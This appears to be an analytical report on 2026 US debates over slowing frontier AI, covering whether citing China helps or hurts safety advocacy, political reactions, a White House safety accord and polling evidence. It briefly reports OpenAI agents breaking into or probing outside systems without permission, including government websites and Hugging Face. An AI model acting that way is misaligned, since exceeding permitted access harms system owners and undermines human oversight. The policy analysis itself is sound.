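Several of Amodei's rivals supported him. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed the same day and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on outside evaluators. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, endorsed the essay without making similar commitments, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

President Trump rejected the idea within days, and competition with China was one of his main reasons. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he said. He told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he wanted "to keep it that way". *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) also reports objections that were not about China. Trump called the warnings "a hoax", told an audience by phone that robots would not take over the world, and asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation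 that could bankrupt them.

House Speaker Mike Johnson cited China more directly. He said on 15 September that the United States could not halt AI development without giving up its edge over China, and that the industry could regulate itself. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted AI companies held accountable for what they built but stressed the importance of staying ahead of China. Qi (2026) relayed both men's remarks from Reuters in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*. Johnson was arguing against a halt, which Amodei had ruled out, saying that companies should slow down only as far as the lead allowed. Despite this qualification, Leavy (2026) took Trump's side on the same grounds in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

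These reactions fit the wedge view's prediction that opponents of a slowdown would cite China, but they are poor evidence that China changed anyone's mind. Trump and Johnson would probably have opposed Amodei's plan even if China had no AI industry. Trump had revoked a Biden administration order on AI oversight soon after taking office in January 2025, and in June 2026 he let companies decide whether the government should review their new models. The House under Johnson had voted in 2025 to stop states from regulating AI.

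Other motives were at work as well:

- **Party loyalty.** Johnson spoke after Trump had dismissed the warnings. On 19 September Trump blamed Democrats for rising concern about AI risk, which made it more awkward for Republicans to share that concern.
- **Industry interests.** Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who called the risks overblown, sells the chips that a slowdown and tighter export controls could both leave unsold. David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, accused Amodei of seeking rules that would hobble newer competitors, and of fearing lawsuits if Anthropic's products enabled a cyberattack.
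- **Distrust of Anthropic.** Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous and wanted regulation. He did not want Amodei to shape it, since Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

Sacks's and Karpf's objections would apply even if nobody had mentioned China. Trump and Johnson chose to mention it, presumably because they expected it to persuade people, but their statements cannot show whether it did. Finding out would require similar groups of people to hear the same proposal, with and without a reference to China, from someone other than the head of an AI company.

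Some Republicans, including Amy Kremer of the group Humans First, did want guardrails. Republican-governed Florida sought to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. The Trump administration had restricted two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for a couple of weeks in June because it feared that users could get around their cybersecurity safeguards. Garekar noted that it used export control law because the United States has no law specifically on AI safety. Helberg later said that these brief curbs on foreign access were meant to keep infrastructure safe. Florida's action and the June restrictions show that some Republicans will constrain American developers despite the competition with China. These actions would support the bridge view only if that competition was the reason for them.

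### The White House accord

In September, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into or probed outside systems without permission, including American government websites. It paused training of its most capable models on 25 September and announced three days later that it would not release its newest one. Senate Republicans blocked attempts to fast-track two safety bills. Voluntary cooperation between companies also had legal problems. Four paying users of AI chatbots filed a proposed class action alleging that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI had broken antitrust law by coordinating a slowdown.

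On 29 September Trump signed an accord on the safety of the most capable AI models with the heads of six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI. According to Lau and colleagues, the companies agreed to internal controls, dedicated oversight teams, outside auditors and an independent committee to review the auditors' findings. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) described the commitments as voluntary. The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies rather than regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

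Like the first step of Amodei's plan, the accord would have outsiders check what companies do. It leaves out the second step, since audits and oversight teams do not limit how fast companies develop AI. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as an instruction to press ahead, sound optimistic and "police yourselves".

In about two weeks, Trump had gone from calling the warnings a hoax to signing a safety agreement. The more likely causes are the break-ins at government websites and the approaching midterm elections, with public opinion souring on AI. Concern about China is not an obvious explanation, because he had used China as a reason to do less. Meanwhile, in November and December, Washington made progress on the chip controls that Amodei wanted, helped by the Megaspeed affair. It was moving towards the measures that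 were supposed to make a slowdown feasible, but it had not committed to slowing down.

Amodei tried again at the end of November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlined a federal law that would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over its own development. He still opposed a pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

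### Talks with Beijing

The third step of Amodei's plan needs China's consent, and Beijing's first reaction was hostile. According to Stan, China's commerce ministry saw the essay as more evidence that Washington wanted "technological hegemony". The foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would hamper efforts to govern AI. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, pointed out that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while asking Washington to hold China back. Others suspected a commercial motive. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese models that anyone can download.

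Later in September, however, Xi Jinping came to Washington for a state visit, and the White House announced steps towards a hotline through which the two countries could report AI incidents to each other. Amodei welcomed it in his second essay and called for coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". The hotline shows that limited cooperation can survive some American export controls, but not that it would survive the near-total controls Amodei proposed, because the administration that negotiated it had approved large sales of H200 chips to China. A hotline is also a much smaller commitment for Beijing than a slowdown would be, since reporting an accident does not require either country to give up any capability.

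Bessent has claimed that talks on AI safety were possible only because the United States leads. If he is right, denial helps restraint by giving Beijing a reason to negotiate, and the China argument could help lead to an international agreement. But a country that is behind also has a reason to refuse, because an agreement to slow down might keep it behind. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argued that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that Washington should be ready to threaten "throttling" and to drop the threat in exchange for pacing on both sides. This threat works only if Washington is willing to hold back when Beijing agrees. Export controls that stay in place whatever China does, as Amodei prefers, give Beijing little to gain by agreeing.

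Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to convince China that it is serious, and then to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, American companies would resume work as slowly as they could without losing. Lifland and Bessent disagree about what would persuade China to negotiate, and a single hotline is too little evidence to settle the question.

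There are signs that people in China share some of the worries behind these proposals. In July 2024 the Communist Party released a document that Matt Sheehan, an expert on Chinese AI policy, considered the clearest indication yet that the party's top leaders were concerned about AI safety. When Xi met President Biden in Peru that November, he reportedly called for more dialogue and treated AI as a global challenge like climate change. Lovely, who cited both, warned that leaders have an incentive to exaggerate how cooperative they are.

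Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher, was blunter the day after Amodei's first essay appeared. He wrote that AI would soon do his programming work as well as he did, but that other companies would carry on if he held back. "I have no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too," he wrote, in a post that Zhang (2026) translated in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*. He did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to share the most advanced AI cheaply and openly, and he especially did not want Anthropic to control it.

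## What advocates claim and what surveys and experiments show

Safety advocates disagree about the China argument partly because they disagree about how Republicans react to it. Few researchers have measured that reaction directly. In polls from 2025 and 2026, most Republican voters support AI safety rules, often even when asked to weigh those rules against American leadership. But a 2024 poll that asked the same question before and after mentioning China found that the mention made voters of both parties less willing to limit AI development.

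### The case for talking about China

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the advocacy group that endorsed the chip bills, presents oversight to Republicans as a security measure that the president already favours. For ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), Morning Consult questioned 750 Republican voters in May about foreign adversaries, terrorists and Trump's remarks on AI safeguards. In the poll, 71% wanted the law to require independent security testing of the most advanced AI systems, and 17% preferred voluntary testing by companies. Rocco, in *Republicans Overwhelmingly Back White House's AI Oversight Proposals*, stressed that Republican voters agreed with the president and wanted him to negotiate with China. A Republican who dislikes regulation can support such testing as national defence. But every respondent was asked the questions in these terms, so the poll cannot show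 whether plainer wording would have drawn as much support.

Anthropic argues that chip controls allow more time for safety work, and Amodei's recent essays repeat this argument. His earlier version was less cautious. In a 2024 essay he described an "entente strategy" in which allied democracies would build AI quickly while keeping key chips from their rivals, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The plan combines chip restrictions with racing, since the democracies would use their lead to get further ahead.

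Competition with China has also helped people who worry about AI risk gain influence in government. Jason Matheny, who had researched threats to human survival at Oxford, was among a small group of officials behind the Biden administration's chip controls. Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes, funded two research organisations that shaped the administration's thinking, as well as a fellowship that placed AI specialists in congressional offices. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer of an "open secret" in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". She was criticising this habit, and her remark applies equally to people who want less oversight.

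### The case against

Technology companies were citing competition with China to resist regulation before most safety groups took up the subject. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, traced the tactic through earlier disputes over antitrust and privacy. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 congressional hearing included the argument that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. In 2021 twelve former senior defence officials signed a letter opposing antitrust bills on security grounds. Politico found that all twelve had ties to organisations that large technology companies funded or were linked to. The AI Now Institute (2025) repeated its criticism in the record of an April 2025 House hearing.

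Opponents of AI safety regulation used the same tactic. In 2024 a website funded by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that SB 1047, a California bill to require safety testing of powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI". Transformer argues that after Trump took office, his officials kept the Biden administration's talk of a race but used it to justify deregulation.

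Advocates can reply that their silence would not stop any of this, and that Congress would then hear about China only from companies that want fewer rules. This is a good reply, but it does not justify every use of the China argument. An advocate who says only that America must lead accepts the opponents' premise without explaining why safety rules are compatible with it.

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, does try to explain this. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, examines what he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. He sets aside whether there is a race and asks whether deregulation would make the country that wins it more secure. The belief depends on three assumptions:

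- **A lead will last.** Abiri replies that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months.
- **Regulation greatly slows innovation.** He argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty and can attract investment.
- **Getting ahead without safeguards improves security.** He expects deregulation to make cyberattacks and disinformation easier in the near term and biological weapons easier to build later. In the long term he fears AI that nobody can control.

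His second reply is the weakest. Much of the research behind it concerns environmental regulation, as he notes, and the reply cannot be used to defend a measure meant to slow AI down. His figures on the lead also create a difficulty for safety advocates, because if Chinese developers catch up within months, American rules alone cannot keep a dangerous capability from someone willing to use a Chinese model. That is a reason to seek an agreement with Beijing, or to tighten chip controls in the hope of prolonging the lead.

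Other critics think talk of a race misrepresents what China wants. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher who has studied the idea of an AI race, calls the story of a race towards decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction" that could become self-fulfilling. He and his co-authors supplied much of the research for Transformer's account. China's main AI strategy does not mention AGI, and its latest five-year plan proposes only to "explore" ways of developing it. The government also has not concentrated the country's computing power, which a state programme to build AGI would probably require. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution similarly told the Select Committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers want to use AI throughout the economy and that AGI is not their goal (Chan 2026).

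Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, also doubt that China is committed to racing yet. They warn that if the United States races, a rival could end up ahead, a war could start, or humanity could be unable to control the resulting AI.

China's apparent lack of interest in a race may result partly from export controls and could change if chips became plentiful, which is awkward for opponents of the controls. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that betting everything on computing power would make little sense for Chinese laboratories, which have fewer advanced chips and less money. The heads of several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, already say they want to build AGI. Still, if the critics are right about Beijing's present aims, the United States can slow down more than most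 politicians assume.

Critics also say that race rhetoric makes cooperation harder. At a Shanghai conference in 2025, a Chinese participant said the first line of the Trump administration's AI plan, which announces a race for "global dominance", made life very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. That is one person's account, and the rhetoric did not prevent later steps towards a hotline.

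### Leaving China out

A third approach appeals to Republicans by emphasizing domestic harms, such as lost jobs, risks to children and the power of technology companies. Some Republican officials support it. Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida promoted an AI "bill of rights" and opposed Trump's efforts to override state laws. Dean Ball, lead author of the Trump administration's AI plan, told POLITICO's *Poll* (2026) that most Republican voters did not accept that having no regulation was best.

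Distrust of technology companies looks like a promising theme, but it may become a Democratic one. In the poll by Americans for Responsible Innovation, 82% of Republicans agreed that "Big Tech" companies building powerful AI should not be allowed to police themselves. Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* (2026) reported similar distrust among voters in general. But 79% of voters in the Fox poll thought that they controlled technology rather than the reverse, and Republicans were slightly more likely than Democrats to think so. The Washington Times (2026) reported that Republicans' views of AI companies have become more favourable since 2024, while Democrats' have become less favourable.

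Domestic harms also tend to prompt domestic remedies. A parent who wants chatbots made safe for children has no particular reason to support limits on how capable AI can become. Advocates who start with domestic harms still have to explain the larger danger from more capable AI.

### Experiments and message tests

In an experiment, researchers give different messages to randomly chosen groups, so that a difference in the answers can be traced to the message. The best-known one on this subject is old. Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial intelligence*, surveyed a nationally representative sample of 2,000 American adults. Everyone read that analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Some people then read one of three short news articles, as GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes:

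- a nationalist article, quoting a senior security official, which said the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China;
- an article on the risks of an arms race, quoting Elon Musk, which said the race could make a catastrophic war more likely;
- an article that gave the same warning but quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

Respondents then rated two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to keep up with China, even if that might worsen the arms race. The other was that it should work with China to avoid the race, for instance through common safety standards, even if that meant giving up some American advantages. People weakly agreed with both, and their answers to one hardly predicted their answers to the other (correlation −0.05).

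Only the article quoting Musk had a clear effect, reducing agreement with military investment by 27%. The experiment suggests that people can want both competition and cooperation until someone explains how one might endanger the other. Everyone had already read about the arms race, which may be why the nationalist article changed little. It also means the experiment cannot show what happens when someone brings up China in a conversation about AI safety. The experiment took place years before ChatGPT, and its questions about China did not cover safety rules for American companies.

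A much newer experiment tested policies but left out China as a rival. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) showed people in seven countries pairs of invented regulatory proposals with randomly varied features in December 2025. Across all the countries, respondents were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal that put safety ahead of innovation. This preference was among the strongest in the United States, where about 2,000 people took part. In the pooled results, the preference did not depend on whether respondents leaned left or right. Americans had no clear preference between national and international rules, whereas people in five of the other countries preferred international ones.

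The most useful recent evidence on messages comes from focus groups. In July and August 2026 the research firm Engagious held "dial tests", in which people rate a message continuously as they hear it, with separate groups of conservative and liberal men and women. A script arguing for safety described present harms, such as job losses and risks to children, then future catastrophes, and then six proposed policies, including stronger export controls on chips. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that participants supported all six policies whether or not they feared a catastrophe.

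At first, warnings of catastrophe from Musk, Altman and Amodei persuaded liberals fairly well, but conservatives doubted them. For the second round, Engagious replaced these warnings with the story of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard the story, and both groups found the danger much more believable. Conservatives became "grudgingly" willing to accept government regulation, though they preferred specific measures to regulation in general.

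Conservatives in the groups worried more than liberals that other countries, especially China, would obtain chips and use them against the United States. Some conservative men also feared that if the United States regulated itself, nothing would bind China, and most of these men supported a binding international agreement. This matters for both the bridge and the wedge view, because a fear usually used to argue against restraint led these men to favour shared restraint. But the groups were small, and Engagious changed several parts of the script between rounds, so the tests cannot isolate the effect of mentioning China, or even prove that the Hugging Face story alone changed minds. Engagious did not report testing an appeal to faith.

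### How mentioning China changes an answer

America's New Majority Project's *Rapid Development of AI Technology & the Chinese Threat* (2024), a May 2024 poll of 2,000 registered voters, is the clearest example of how raising the subject of China affects opinion. The pollsters worked with Gingrich360, the company of former Republican House Speaker Newt Gingrich. They first asked whether people preferred policies that let Americans develop AI "as quickly as possible" or policies that limited its development.

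The pollsters then told respondents that slowing American AI could make China and its Communist Party the world leader, and asked whether that or rapid development at home was the greater risk. Republicans chose Chinese leadership over rapid development by 47% to 35%, while Democrats chose rapid development by 41% to 37%. The pollsters also asked how far respondents trusted the Chinese Communist Party to comply with an agreement to limit AI, and 74% did not trust it. They then repeated the original question.

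| Group | Wanted limits, before | Wanted limits, after | Wanted speed, before | Wanted speed, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All voters | 66% | 50% | 19% | 33% |
| Republicans | 66% | 50% | 19% | 35% |
| Democrats | 64% | 50% | 24% | 36% |
| Independents | 67% | 51% | 14% | 26% |

Support for limits fell by 16 percentage points, about a quarter of its original level. Nearly all of the loss went to rapid development, and the undecided share rose only from 15% to 17%. Democrats moved almost as far as Republicans, so the subject of China weakened support for limits without dividing the parties. In its advice on using the results, America's New Majority Project noted that the Chinese threat "can soften support for restrictions", but that rapid development remained a minority position.

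The poll probably overstates the effect. It had no control group that answered the main question twice without hearing about China, so some of the change may come from repeating the question. The questions in between were also one-sided. They did not mention that an AI system could escape human control, or that China might face the same danger.

A month later, the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a nonprofit that favours a cautious approach to AI, offered voters a different choice about what the United States should do with its advantage. Half wanted it to enforce safety limits and demanding tests so that no country could build a powerful AI system. Only 23% wanted to build such systems as fast as possible to outpace China, TIME reported. Voters who hear about China may not choose speed if the question also offers a way to use American strength for safety.

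### What polls show by party

Most Democrats and Republicans choose safety over speed when the survey question doesn't mention China. Gallup found that 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans would keep rules for AI safety and data security even if the rules slowed AI development.

Naming China in the trade-off does not reverse the result. In April 2026, the firm Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters about stricter AI rules that might cause the United States to lose its lead over China. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that a majority preferred the rules and that more Republicans wanted regulation than opposed it. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) describes a poll for a coalition of artists' groups in which AI guardrails were also more popular than American leadership over China in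 technology.

Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found that 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats considered it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI. But only 17% of Republicans, and 12% of all adults, thought the United States was ahead of China. This is a problem for Amodei's plan to slow down by the length of the American lead, since few Americans believe there is one.

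The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) poll of 1,007 likely voters in June 2026 allows a closer comparison of wordings. The figures below come from the institute's *AI Toplines* (2026).

| Position | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| Support a formal safety review of advanced models before release | 66% | 64% |
| Support government tests for national security risks | 65% | 56% |
| Support export controls on AI for China, Russia and other adversaries | 72% | 61% |
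| Prefer safety review to a focus on helping American companies develop AI quickly | 62% | 74% |
| Support shared safety standards with other countries, after hearing that China might continue without restrictions | 49% | 55% |
| Prefer a temporary ban on more powerful AI to no regulation | 56% | 73% |

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) correctly emphasises that Republicans are more supportive than Democrats when a question concerns security. But the first two rows give little support to the idea that security wording increases Republican support. Republicans were no more supportive of national security tests than of a general safety review. The parties differed on the tests because fewer Democrats supported them than supported the review. This is only a rough test of the bridge view, because the two questions differed in other ways and every respondent answered both.

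The institute also calls the 11-point gap on export controls the widest between the parties, but its own figures show a 17-point gap on the temporary ban, with Republicans less supportive. Most Republicans still preferred a ban to no regulation, but only 18% chose it over mandatory safeguards.

Support for denying AI chips to China is strong in both parties. In a May 2026 survey of 1,000 Americans by the conservative think tank American Compass and the pollster YouGov, 67% of Republicans and 50% of Democrats wanted to ban all sales of AI chips to China (American Compass, 2026). Supporters' reasons are more encouraging for safety advocates than those members of Congress give. Of those who wanted the ban, 44% chose the argument that AI is dangerous, especially in the hands of an authoritarian government, and 17% chose the need for the biggest possible lead. The first argument still concerns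 who has the technology, so people can accept it without supporting limits on American developers.

Republican opinion on an agreement with China depends heavily on how pollsters describe it. In a poll by Americans for Responsible Innovation, 77% of Republicans favoured Trump sitting down with China to "force them to agree to American rules". That is 28 points more than the share who supported shared standards in the AIPI poll, where the question included the objection about China. The two polls asked about different agreements, so wording may not explain the whole gap. Still, Republicans are probably more likely to support a deal they see as an American victory than one they see as a concession, but Beijing would be less likely to accept a deal seen as an American victory.

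*Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) analysed a spring 2025 survey of 2,000 adults, 72% of whom rated their concern about Chinese leadership in AI at six or higher on a ten-point scale. People who were more concerned were more likely to want the US government or private firms to run the most capable AI, but concern was not significantly linked to support for a multinational partnership. The most common answer was "none of the above". Among people who chose an arrangement, partnerships between countries or between government and business were the most popular.

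### From voters to legislators

None of these studies included members of Congress, who have reasons to act differently from voters. One reason is that few people choose candidates based on AI policy. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters that ended in June 2026, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). A legislator can therefore ignore a large majority for safety rules with little risk of losing votes.

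Opponents of those rules care more about the issue and spend more on it. Leading the Future, a political fund launched by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, has raised over $100 million to support pro-industry candidates and oppose policies that it says would help China gain "global AI superiority", Transformer reported. Republican legislators also face pressure from the White House. The Trump administration told Utah Republicans that it categorically opposed an AI safety bill there, according to POLITICO. DeSantis's "bill of rights" failed in Florida, which Republicans control.
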